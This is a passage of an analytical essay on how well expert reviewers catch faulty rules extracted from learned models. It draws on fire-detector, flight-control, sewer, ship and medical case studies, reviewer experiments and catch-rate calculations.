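### Cooling water in a power station

A steam power station pumps cold water through the tubes of a condenser to turn steam from the turbine back into water. Dirt on the tubes slows heat transfer, and debris can block them. In 2005, researchers trained a fuzzy min-max network, which stores what it learns as boxes, to detect and diagnose both problems from real sensor measurements. They extracted fuzzy if-then rules from the network and reported that these were compatible with what was known about the system and with the opinions of experts who helped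 maintain it.

These readers knew the hazard, which cannot be said of the readers in most reports. But "compatible" could describe different procedures. The experts may have written down the rules they expected before they saw the learned ones, so the network could have failed the comparison. Or they may have been shown the learned rules and asked for comments, and then they only had to find nothing wrong. The word also leaves open how many experts there were, how many rules they read and whether they rejected any.

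Even a careful reader can judge only part of such a rule from general knowledge. An engineer knows that when heat transfer is poor, the steam stays much hotter than the water leaving the condenser. A rule that links a large temperature difference to poor heat transfer agrees with that knowledge whether its box begins at 4 degrees or at 8. Similarly, in the example fire detector, a fire engineer's opinion that smoke and CO together indicate a fire fits a both-high score of either 1.0 or 0.55, although a detector with the lower score needs much more CO to sound in thick smoke.

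The researchers also varied the network's settings and used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much a performance figure depends on chance. This is good practice, but it tests only whether the performance is stable, not whether the rules are.

### Rules that people wrote from the data

Fire research offers an early comparison between hand-written rules and a network. Milke and McAvoy (1995), in *Analysis of Signature Patterns for Discriminating Fire Detection With Multiple Sensors*, produced smoke and vapours from many small sources, including flaming samples, solids that broke down in heat without burning (pyrolysis), and household liquids from an atomizer. They measured gases, temperature and the dimming of light, and looked for patterns. According to the survey *Automatic Fire Detection*, their expert system used three sensors: CO, carbon dioxide and a Taguchi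 sensor, a metal-oxide element that responds to many vapours. The patterns amount to roughly these rules:

- If the carbon dioxide peak is very high, there is a flaming fire.
- If it is not, but the CO peak is high and the Taguchi response is low, there is a fire without flames.
- Otherwise, the source is harmless.

Three experiments with pyrolysing solids did not fit the pattern for CO and the Taguchi sensor. A neural network then classified everything correctly except one pyrolysing fire, so it must have got at least two of those three right. It apparently relied on something in the measurements that the people had missed, and extracted rules might have shown what it was.

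People wrote the rules after looking at these same experiments, so neither result predicts how well the rules would work on new fires. The three exceptions only measure how well the rules fit the experiments. Larger experiments provided a tougher test. *Application of Neural Networks for Discriminating Fire Detectors* (Milke, 1995) reports that a similar expert system correctly identified the source in 85% of these cases and that neural networks did better, though the abstract does not give their score.

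An error rate of 15% is high for an alarm, and it matters a great deal whether the errors were missed fires or false alarms from cooking fumes. Still, a short list of hand-written rules is a useful benchmark, because there's little point in asking experts to review a learned rule base that does no better.

### Twelve samples instead of a rule base

Wang, Yan and Dou described a smoke and heat detector in the 2001 NIST proceedings. It stores its rules in the weights of a neural network, and nobody reported extracting any of them. The only rules written down were its twelve training samples.

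The network has an unusual design so that people can write its training samples. A person can say how likely a fire is for a given reading, but not what the system's fuzzy values should be just before the last step. Those values can't be worked out from the final output, because different values can give the same output. If the output is the value for "fire" divided by the sum of the values for "fire" and "no fire", then 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.75, and so do 0.9 and 0.3. Wang, Yan and Dou therefore added the last step to the network as extra layers, so that training could start from the final answer and pass the error back through them.

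They printed four of the twelve samples. "Trend" indicates whether a signal has been rising.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 3 | Sample 5 | Sample 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature level | 0.70 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Temperature trend | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Smoke level | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Smoke trend | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Probability of fire | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Probability of smouldering fire | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

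In sample 3, a smouldering fire is more probable than a fire, which is impossible if a smouldering fire counts as a fire. If "fire" means only flaming fires, some sources would have to be both at once, because the two probabilities add up to 1.25. Samples 1 and 11 differ only in smoke level, which is zero in sample 1 and almost the maximum in sample 11, but they have the same probability of fire. This may be because the smoke in sample 11 is not rising, but the paper doesn't give a reason.

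After 8,180 training steps, the error was below 0.0001, so the network had learned the samples almost perfectly, including any mistakes in them. It raised the alarm 11% to 43% earlier than the conventional detector at low sensitivity, depending on the test fire, but the training samples came from these same fires. In about 24 hours of recordings without a fire, it gave no false alarms, while the conventional detector gave one.

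The plan for later learning is more worrying. Wang, Yan and Dou argued that real fires are so rare that any alarm during a long period of observation must be false, and that the detector could use the readings as new training data. If a real fire occurred in that period, the detector would learn to ignore fires like it. The proposal has no step for someone to read the changed rules and no limits of the kind the York group wanted.

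### Interval rules from a NASA F-15

In 2004, Darrah, Taylor and Skias examined a flight controller in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*. The controller is not a detector, but the paper gives the extraction algorithm in full. NASA had flown a heavily modified F-15 whose control system was meant to cope with failures, such as a control surface that no longer moves properly. One neural network, trained in advance and then fixed, supplied basic estimates of how the aircraft responds to its controls. Another kept learning in flight to allow for changes.

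The learning network is a dynamic cell structure, a relative of the self-organising maps that the York group used. Each unit stands for one point in the space of possible readings, and every reading belongs to the nearest unit. All the readings that belong to one unit form its Voronoi region. The algorithm turns each unit into a rule:

1. During training, record which unit is nearest to each training reading.
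2. Collect all the readings that share a unit.
3. For each input, find the smallest and largest value in that collection.
4. Join these ranges with AND to form the antecedent. The consequent is the unit's class or, if the outputs are numbers, the range of each output.

The resulting rules are not fuzzy. Each describes a box, and a Voronoi region is usually not a box.

Two units for the fire detector's inputs are enough to show the problem. Suppose CO counts in tens of ppm when the network measures distance, the "no fire" unit is at smoke 2 and 20 ppm, and the "fire" unit is at smoke 5 and 50 ppm. The border between their regions is the slanting line s + 0.1c = 7. Suppose also that the "no fire" unit was nearest to training readings of (1, 10), (5, 10) and (1, 50), and the "fire" unit to (6, 20), (2, 60) and (6, 60). The algorithm then prints two rules:

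- If smoke is between 1 and 5 and CO is between 10 and 50 ppm, there is no fire.
- If smoke is between 2 and 6 and CO is between 20 and 60 ppm, there is a fire.

More than half of each box lies inside the other. The network classifies a reading of 4.5 and 45 ppm as a fire, although it satisfies both rules, and does the same for a reading of 7 and 10 ppm, which satisfies neither. An expert who approved the first rule would have approved behavior that the network doesn't have.

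Darrah and colleagues called their algorithm a simplistic attempt to capture the regions. They planned to describe the regions' true shapes better, but warned that such a description might be no easier to understand than the weights.

They measured fidelity on the Iris dataset, a standard set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They trained on four fifths of the flowers, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every flower had been in a test set. The rules matched the network's output on 82% of the flowers, leaving 27 mismatches. They do not report how many of the 27 satisfied no rule and how many satisfied rules for different species. An 82% match is poor for an easy problem with only four inputs.

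There is no such figure for the aircraft. The flight data came from an F-15 simulator, with seven inputs and 26 outputs divided among five networks, and Darrah and colleagues were still looking for a way to measure the accuracy of those rules. They compared the rules with the project's software requirements and interface document, and discussed what such a comparison could reveal:

- A rule might cover values outside the permitted range of an input.
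- A range might include zero for speed or altitude, which should never be zero in this use.
- The outputs might change abruptly between neighbouring regions when the designers want a smooth transition.
- Learning after a failure might have extended the network beyond the conditions that the designers expected.

They report no actual fault found in this way, no change to the network, and no reading by pilots or aerodynamics experts.

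The first check is also limited, because it can reveal bad training data but can easily miss a badly placed unit. Darrah and colleagues were concerned that units wrongly started at zero could distort the regions so that they admit values outside the flight envelope. But the edges of each box are the smallest and largest training readings, not the edges of the region. If all the training readings were within the limits, all the boxes will be too, however far the regions extend.

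The three flight rules in the paper all depend on speed, altitude and two airflow angles. The first applies from an altitude of about 20,271 upwards, and the other two end at 20,264 or lower, so none of them covers 20,268, though another rule might. In all three, two of the four outputs are always exactly zero. That may be correct for this aircraft, or the training data may never have exercised those outputs. An aerodynamics expert could probably settle the question quickly, but unfortunately no such review was reported.

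### Nineteen rules for sewer pipes

*A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (Le, Ma and Straccia, 2026) describes a system that combines an image network with fuzzy rules, but the rules do not come from a neural network. The data are 3,244 images from sewer inspections in France. The image network estimates the degree to which each of 14 standard inspection codes applies, such as "crack" or "roots in pipeline". The fuzzy rules then turn these degrees into a severity class from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe), which helps engineers decide which pipes to repair first.

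An ordinary decision tree produced the 19 rules, one for each path through the tree. It learned from codes already attached to the images and from severity labels. Five large language models scored each of the inspectors' written notes from 1 to 5, and the rounded average became the label. Le and colleagues write that further expert validation would make the labels more reliable. They don't report that any sewer engineer read the rules.

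They did print all 19, however, so anyone can read them. I.e., with clear-cut codes, a reader can find at least these problems:

- Every rule for class 4 requires the code "inspection abandoned". An inspector may well abandon an inspection because the pipe is in a bad state, but that is something that happened to the inspection, and a picture of the pipe may not show it.
- A cracked pipe gets class 3, but a pipe with a crack and surface damage gets class 2. Likewise, a deformed pipe gets class 3, or class 2 if the "water level" code also applies. Both cases violate monotonicity if the added code is a danger sign.
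- Any break or collapse leads to class 5. Only 36 of the 59 training images with that code had that label. The paper's own sample record, a partial collapse with small roots, has the label 4, so the rule gets it wrong.

The results show the class-4 problem. The table gives the number of test images each method classified correctly, calculated from the published percentages. In the last column, the rules were applied to the correct codes instead of the network's estimates.

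| Severity class | Test images | Image network alone | Codes and rules | Rules with correct codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 151 | 196 | 208 |
| 2 | 53 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| 3 | 47 | 20 | 17 | 34 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 326 | 207 | 244 | 281 |

Overall accuracy rose from 63.5% to 74.8% with the rules. But nearly all the improvement was in class 1, and assigning every pipe to class 1 would have given an accuracy of 64.1%. The system with rules correctly identified only one of the 13 class-4 pipes and put six of them in the mildest class. Le and colleagues acknowledge the weak result for class 4 and trace one such error to a very low estimate for "inspection abandoned". Better image recognition would only partly fix this, since the rules identified just five of the 13 even when given the correct codes.

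The rules made it possible to find the cause of the error, which the image network alone would not have done. But finding a fault in 19 rules is much easier after seeing that 12 of 13 pipes went wrong. Engineers reading the rules before the test might have accepted "inspection abandoned" as a sensible sign of trouble.

### A new set of rules for every reading

*Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis, 2026) describes a neural network meant to detect wear in a frigate's propulsion system before the system fails. The data come from a simulator. The network includes a fuzzy layer, but an engineer can't interpret its fuzzy sets because they apply to numbers computed by earlier layers, not to pressures or temperatures.

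The readable rules come from a second model, a small fuzzy decision tree. To explain each reading, the method collects similar readings, records the network's outputs for them, and fits a new tree. The meanings of "low" and "high" also change each time, because the method sets them from the smallest and largest values among those similar readings. Experts therefore cannot approve a rule base before the system goes into use. They could only read explanations one at a time as the system produces them.

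The network scored 0.99 for both the compressor and the turbine, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every worn case above every healthy one. A support vector machine, a much older method, scored the same. To test the explanations, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues made artificial data sets with three known relevant inputs. The trees' choice of inputs agreed with the correct ones by more than 90% on average. This shows that the trees can find the right inputs, but not that the thresholds are right.

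No marine engineer is reported to have read the rules. The paper instead calls the explanations consistent with the literature, which reports that dirt in the compressor and turbine raises fuel consumption and exhaust temperature. The published examples do not support this very well:

- One rule says that the compressor is degraded if the exhaust gas pressure is low. "Low", "medium" and "high" together span 0.005 bar, and a pressure of 1.05 bar belongs to all three. Ordinary weather changes air pressure by several times that amount, so on a real ship the rule might follow the weather unless the system corrects for it.
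- Another rule uses a temperature called T2. The paper defines it as the temperature of the air leaving the compressor, but treats it as the exhaust temperature when comparing the rule with the literature.
- The T2 of the degraded example is given as 789 °C. Air compressed from 15 °C to the stated 23 bar would reach about 430 °C in an ideal compressor and perhaps 500 °C in a real one, so the figure is probably in kelvin.
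- The degraded example burns less fuel than the healthy one, 1.762 against 1.828 kg per second, at almost the same propeller torque.

A dirty compressor does heat its air more, so the T2 rule may be right for a different reason. Two examples are also weak evidence about fuel, especially as the turbine's condition may differ between them. But a marine engineer would ask these questions, and the phrase "consistent with the literature" obscures them, as "compatible" may have done for the condenser.

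### Systems in service

These reports describe research systems, so a survey of industrial practice would be more informative about detectors that people depend on. Lisboa's 2001 survey for the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) covered neural networks in safety-related industry. Kurd and Kelly describe it as an extensive review and name medicine, process control and defence as typical fields. They say the networks are kept to an advisory role because there is no convincing safety argument for anything more.

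When an advisory system learns a bad rule, a person can reject its advice before it does harm. A bedroom smoke alarm lacks this safeguard because everyone who could overrule it is asleep. Good results with advisory systems are therefore weak evidence that a detector can safely act alone.

Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes a newer HSE report based on about 250 cases of AI in development or use. The main areas include failure monitoring and control of process plant. The count covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of these systems have rules that an expert could read.

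### What case reports can show

The condenser study suggests that maintenance experts can make sense of rules from a network trained on real plant data. The sewer study shows that a short, readable rule base can still contain serious faults. Neither study can show what proportion of such faults experts find, because the total number of faults is unknown.

Selective publication makes this worse. Suppose 20 teams each show a set of rules to experts, who approve ten of the sets at random. Ten teams publish that experts agreed with their rules. The other ten retrain their networks and ask again, or write about something else. Every published report then records approval, even though the approval means nothing. Real experts surely do better than chance, but a collection of favourable reports can't show by how much.

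The comparisons in these studies also do not isolate the effect of expert review. Wang, Yan and Dou compared their detector with a conventional one, and Le and colleagues compared a system with rules against one without. To measure what expert review adds, a developer would have to take one trained rule base, let experts correct one copy, leave another unchanged, and test both on the same fires. None of these studies did that. The fire, flight, sewer and ship reports do not mention anyone changing a rule because a reader objected to it.

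Developers could make such reports much more useful with little extra work by printing the complete rule base, as Le and colleagues did, along with the experts' objections and what was done about each one. Even mistaken objections would be worth including, because they would show that the experts had examined the rules carefully.

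## Experiments on whether reviewers notice wrong rules

To measure what share of wrong rules reviewers catch, an experimenter has to know beforehand which rules are wrong. Studies of people reading learned models often measure something easier, such as whether readers can apply a rule correctly or are willing to use it. Useful evidence for fuzzy detectors comes from experiments with ordinary rules, decision trees and formulas that predict apartment prices. A fuzzy rule base is probably harder to judge than any of these, because the reader also has to keep track of membership functions and how neighbouring rules average out.

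### Accepting false rules and rejecting true ones

A reviewer can accept a false rule that seems plausible or reject a true one that seems surprising. The effect of either mistake on the detector depends on whether the rule makes an alarm more or less likely.

| | Rule pushes towards an alarm | Rule pushes towards silence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts a false rule | More false alarms | More missed detections |
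| Reviewer rejects a true rule | More missed detections | More false alarms |

In the example detector, the rule "if smoke is high and CO is low, then 0.3" makes an alarm less likely. If a reviewer accepts the rule, the detector will miss the armchair fire, but if the reviewer raises the score to 0.6, the alarm will sound at every shower.

The rule "if smoke is low and CO is high, then 0.6" makes an alarm more likely. A reviewer who believes there is no fire without smoke might lower the 0.6 to 0.3. But some smouldering fires give off a lot of CO before much smoke reaches the ceiling. The original detector sounds at about 53 ppm of CO even in clear air. After the change, it never sounds in clear air, whatever the CO level, and at 60 ppm it sounds only once the smoke reading reaches about 3.1.

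If a missed fire is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as in Siebel's example, a developer should double-check every approval of a rule that keeps the detector silent and every objection to a rule that makes it sound the alarm. The objections are easier to forget, because a false rule left in the detector may still show up in a later test, while people have little reason to reconsider a true rule once a reviewer has removed it. Before acting on an objection, the developer can run the detector with and without the rule on recordings kept out of training, which takes little effort.

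### What makes experts willing to use a rule

In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) asked two neurologists to rate learned rules for spotting early dementia. The data came from an Alzheimer's disease registry and included answers to standard screening questions, such as whether the patient knew the date or could recall an address. The rules were non-fuzzy and arranged in a decision list, in which the first rule that applies decides the case.

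The learning program often treated a sign of impairment as a sign of health, or the reverse. One of its rules classed a patient as normal if the patient had more than five years of education, did not know the date and did not know the name of a nearby street. The lists averaged 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 were reversed in this way. Pazzani and colleagues blamed chance patterns in small groups of patients, and the way the program picked a single best condition when several were about equally informative.

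The researchers then added monotonicity constraints. For each question, a person told the program which answers pointed towards impairment, and the program ignored any condition that pointed the other way. Accuracy on new patients was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. When the researchers reversed every constraint, so that old age counted as evidence against dementia, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily have put the reversed rules into use.

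For the survey, the program produced 16 lists with the constraints and 16 without. Each neurologist received the lists in random order, on separate sheets of paper, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients.

| | Mean rating without constraints | Mean rating with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1, who knew the aim of the research | 3.25 | 5.56 |
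| Neurologist 2, who did not | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both neurologists clearly preferred the constrained lists. Their willingness correlated more strongly with the number of wrong-way conditions (0.43 and 0.62) than with the total number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02). They gave only overall ratings, so the survey doesn't show how often they noticed individual faults. A program can find wrong-way conditions on its own, so experts' time is better spent on other kinds of fault.

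Constrained lists can still contain errors for reviewers to find. The third rule in one of them classes any patient with more than 17 years of education as normal. The list applies this rule only to patients whose answers did not qualify them as normal under the first two rules, so a retired professor who can neither recall the address nor say the months backwards would still be classed as normal. The rule violates no constraint, because in these data dementia is less likely with more education. A reviewer would notice the problem only by thinking about the patient.

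The two neurologists also differed in how high they rated the lists, averaging 4.4 and 1.3 over all 32. If a rating of 5 had counted as approval, the average constrained list would have passed with one neurologist and failed with the other, although they agreed on which kind of list was better. Asking experts to compare two versions of a rule base may therefore be more dependable than asking them to approve one, though two neurologists are far too few to settle this.

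Neurologist 2's low ratings may also include some rejections of good rules. Earlier models from the same group had outperformed the average practitioner at this kind of screening, and the constrained lists were about 90% accurate. Still, rejecting a surprising rule often lowers accuracy little, if at all, because another rule base may fit the data equally well. In an earlier study that Pazzani and colleagues cite, a computer search found over 25,000 decision trees that fitted the same 20 training examples.

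*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001) extended the work to a second data set, on the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing, on average, to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. This makes the first result more credible, but experts' willingness to use a rule doesn't show whether they would notice if it were wrong.

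### Reading rules correctly

People have to understand what a rule does before they can judge it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared four ways of presenting a classifier: decision tables, trees with two branches at each step, ordinary rules, and oblique rules, which use weighted sums. The study measured how accurately, quickly and confidently people answered questions about each classifier. The participants, who were inexperienced, did best on all three measures with decision tables. Larger classifiers led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers.

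The example detector illustrates why tables can help. Training lowered its both-high score from 1.0 to 0.55, which is wrong because it is below the adjacent score of 0.6. A two-by-two table puts these scores next to each other, whereas someone reading a list of sentences has to remember one while looking for the other.

Size is a more serious problem. A detector with four sensors and three words for each has 81 scores and 216 pairs of neighbours to compare. If a reviewer spent 20 seconds on each pair, checking monotonicity alone would take 72 minutes. The experiment showed that larger classifiers are harder to read, but it didn't measure fatigue. To do that, an experimenter would have to give people rules of similar difficulty in random order and see whether they miss more faults towards the end.

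Comprehension also doesn't imply criticism. Anyone can correctly apply the rule that patients who don't know the date are normal.

### What makes a rule plausible

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines comprehensibility, justifiability and plausibility separately. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from existing knowledge, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. In one example, people rated explanations for why some cities have a high quality of living. They gave high ratings to "many events take place" and low ratings to a rule based on having at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000, although both rules separate good cities from bad ones well.

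Fürnkranz and colleagues found no sign that people prefer shorter rules, although rule-learning programs usually favour them and developers tend to assume that readers do too. They showed 390 crowd workers pairs of learned rules, one shorter and one longer, and asked them to judge on a five-point scale which was more plausible. The workers made nearly 3,000 judgements on 158 pairs, which covered traffic accidents, quality of living, films and poisonous mushrooms. In two of these four subjects, they preferred the longer rules.

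One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a more general one that covers it. "If smoke is high and CO is high and the temperature is rising, then there is a fire" sounds more like a description of a fire than the same rule without the temperature condition. But when AND is computed by multiplication, adding a condition can never make a rule fire more strongly. If each condition is true to degree 0.75, the rule with two conditions fires at 0.56 and the rule with three at 0.42. For a smouldering fire that hardly warms the room, the longer rule may not fire at all. A reviewer who prefers the longer rule because it is more detailed could be choosing one that misses more fires.

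The experiment does not show that people prefer false rules, because the rules in most pairs were about equally accurate on the data and choosing the longer one was usually not a mistake. The instructions also told workers that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct. The researchers chose subjects in which participants could understand a rule but not reliably tell whether it was valid. A fire engineer reading a rule about smoke should be able to tell at least some of the time. The result is best taken as a warning about asking reviewers whether a rule "looks reasonable", since that question, like the experiment, measures plausibility.

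### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known case of people catching a dangerous learned rule comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one program learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, the opposite of what a doctor would expect.

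Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that asthmatics often seek care sooner. The rule correctly described patients who had received this treatment, but the project team wanted to use it to decide who should receive treatment. Sending asthmatics home because of their low death rate would have denied them the intensive care that lowered it.

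More testing on similar records would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care. A model with the rule would probably have scored slightly better than one without it. This is a good argument for expert review, because a doctor knows how the data came about, which cannot be learned from the test set.

The same thing could happen with fires if a developer labels recordings as dangerous only when the fire did serious damage. In rooms with sprinklers, a rapid rise in temperature would rarely lead to much damage, so the network might learn that heat in those rooms is harmless. The rule would fit the recordings, but it would be disastrous in a device that decides when to turn the sprinklers on.

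The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one data set, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern as well. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they could not tell what else the networks had got wrong. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

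Their caution was justified. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to a data set of 14,199 patients from the old study. They trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the patients and kept the rest for testing. The model adds up 56 terms, which are a separate risk curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana's group suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that nobody noticed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. The group believes that the neural network had learned these patterns anyway.

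The reviewers in the 1990s thus caught a bad rule they were shown, but they could not have caught faults that appeared in no rule. The same limit applies to any detector that runs on a network while its reviewers read rules derived in some other way.

The newer model's risk curve for heart rate also looked strange, but had an innocent explanation. The curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the data contained no rates in that range. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because normal or unmeasured rates had been entered as 0. A reviewer might have rejected the whole curve as absurd, including its correct finding that very high and very low rates are dangerous. The right response was to ask how people had recorded the data. Fire engineers could ask the same about a CO reading of 0 ppm, which might mean clean air or an unplugged sensor.

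This case report doesn't give the number of reviewers or the number of bad rules they accepted. It shows that reading rules can catch a fault that testing would miss, but not how often this happens.

### When a visible model makes mistakes harder to catch

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) measured whether people corrected a model's mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The experimenters varied only whether the model appeared to use two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its formula. Any difference in the answers therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

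In the first experiment, participants saw ten ordinary apartments, then two unusual ones for which the model's prices were badly wrong. One of the unusual apartments had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. People who saw a formula also corrected the two large mistakes less well than people who saw no formula.

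This surprised the researchers, who ran three more experiments:

- In the second, they scaled the prices down to typical US levels, and the results were much the same.
- In the third, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model. This time, seeing the formula had no detectable effect on how well they corrected the large mistakes.
- In the fourth, they dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction and showed some participants a message that pointed out the unusual apartments. Without the message, people who saw a formula again did worse at correcting the mistakes. With it, the difference disappeared.

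Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the formula distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. Participants in the first two experiments may also have kept their own estimates too close to the number they had just guessed the model would give. Both explanations fit the results, but the experiments did not test them separately.

Fire engineers reviewing a detector know their subject much better than these participants did, and they judge the rules themselves instead of one price at a time. "Correcting a mistake" in these experiments only meant giving a better price, and participants did not have to say what was wrong with the formula. The effect should therefore not be expected to be the same size for fire engineers. The distraction may well affect them too, however, because a reviewer working through 81 scores has little attention left for unusual fires. A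 developer could reduce it with little effort by asking for the expert's own judgement first and pointing out the unusual cases, as in the third and fourth experiments.

### How many wrong rules survive two reviewers

None of these studies gives a catch rate for fuzzy rules, so this example uses an invented rate to illustrate what review could achieve. Suppose a rule base contains five wrong rules, and each of two reviewers catches any given one with probability 0.6. If the reviewers work independently, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. On average, 5 × 0.16 = 0.8 wrong rules go unnoticed, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. A third independent reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce the average to 0.32 and the chance to about 28%.

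Real reviewers are rarely independent in this sense. Two fire engineers who trained at the same institute have read the same textbooks and will tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that three of the wrong rules are easy, so each reviewer catches them with probability 0.9, and the other two go against something both reviewers believe, so each catches them with probability only 0.15. The average catch rate is still 0.6. But the expected number of survivors is now

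3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.85² = 0.03 + 1.445 = 1.475,

nearly twice as many as before. Almost all of them are the hard rules, so a third reviewer with the same training reduces the number only to about 1.23. If the two reviewers missed exactly the same rules every time, two would survive on average, and the second reviewer would add nothing.

Choosing someone who finds different rules difficult would help more. A heating engineer who has spent years looking for CO leaks may notice a fault that every fire investigator overlooks, even with a lower catch rate overall. If the heating engineer caught the two hard rules with probability 0.6 and the three easy ones with probability 0.4, their overall catch rate would be 0.48. Yet a fire engineer and the heating engineer together would let through an average of 3 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.86 wrong rules, compared with 1.475 for two fire engineers.

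### Measuring and improving a review

A developer can measure the catch rate by planting wrong rules in the copy that reviewers read. Crowdsourcing platforms already do something similar. The one that Fürnkranz and colleagues used can mix questions with known answers with the real ones, and it removes workers who get too many wrong. If a fire engineer finds six of ten planted rules, the best estimate of the catch rate is 0.6, but with only ten planted rules, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.88. If five rules are wrong and two independent reviewers share a catch rate in that range, both will miss between 0.07 and 2.7 of the wrong rules on average.

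The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. Wrong-way conditions are easy to plant, but a program should already have removed any real ones. Rules like the asthma rule are more useful to plant, because they fit the recordings and only someone who knows the subject would see why they are wrong.

The copy should also include some true rules that look strange, such as one that fire tests have confirmed. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects every rule gets a perfect score. Neurologist 2, whose ratings for the unconstrained lists averaged 0.25 out of 10, came close to rejecting everything. Including both kinds of rule lets the developer estimate how often reviewers accept wrong rules and how often they reject true ones.

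Reviewers should not know which version of a rule base the developer prefers. In the dementia survey, the constraints raised the ratings by 2.31 points for the neurologist who knew the aim and by 2.13 for the one who didn't, so a wish to please the researchers doesn't fully explain the preference for constrained lists. A developer can print the rule base before and after a correction and give both versions, unlabelled and in random order, to someone outside the project.

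Before showing experts the rules, the developer can describe concrete situations, such as thick smoke from an armchair with 25 ppm of CO, and ask them to write down whether the alarm should sound. The developer then compares their answers with the detector's. In this case the experts would presumably want an alarm, while the detector's score is 0.3875, so the comparison shows the disagreement without anyone having to find it in the rules. The experiments with apartments support asking for people's own judgement first, although they did not test this on experts or on rules.

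Experts can also check the general direction of a relationship, such as whether an increase in a sign should always make a hazard more likely. A program can then enforce the expert's answer as a constraint on every rule. Van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen (2008), in *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts*, studied this kind of check in Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of several variables depend on each other.

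Finally, two reviewers' lists of faults can be used to estimate roughly how many faults both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. The estimated total is the number of faults the first reviewer found, times the number the second found, divided by the number both found. In the example with independent reviewers, each finds three faults on average and both find 1.8 of the same ones, which gives 3 × 3 / 1.8 = 5, the correct total. With the two hard rules, each reviewer still finds three on average, but they have 2.475 in common, and the estimate drops to about 3.6. Reviewers who share blind spots find more of the same faults, so the method underestimates the total.

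## Physical tests, certification and field records

In a fire test, a laboratory lights a fire under the detector and checks whether the alarm sounds. The result doesn't depend on whether a reviewer noticed a wrong rule, and the method works equally well for a fuzzy rule base, an unreadable network or a single threshold. Its main weakness is that laboratories can run only a few dozen test fires, which somebody has to choose.

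### Approval by test fire

European smoke detectors have to meet EN 54, a family of standards with a separate part for each type of device. Part 7 covers ordinary smoke detectors, and Parts 29 to 31 cover combinations of smoke, heat and CO sensors. BRE's *Testing the response of smoke detectors* explains that the standards use four test fires: smouldering wood, smouldering cotton, burning polyurethane foam and burning heptane. The laboratory mounts four detectors on the ceiling, and to pass, all four must sound in every fire before it reaches a set end point. For the smouldering fires, the end point is when the smoke blocks about 37% of a light beam over one metre.

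The example detector might well fail a heptane fire test. Burning heptane produces a lot of soot but relatively little CO, and the detector does not alarm at any smoke reading if CO is at or below 20 ppm. One test fire could therefore expose a fault that reviewers might miss because the four rules look plausible.

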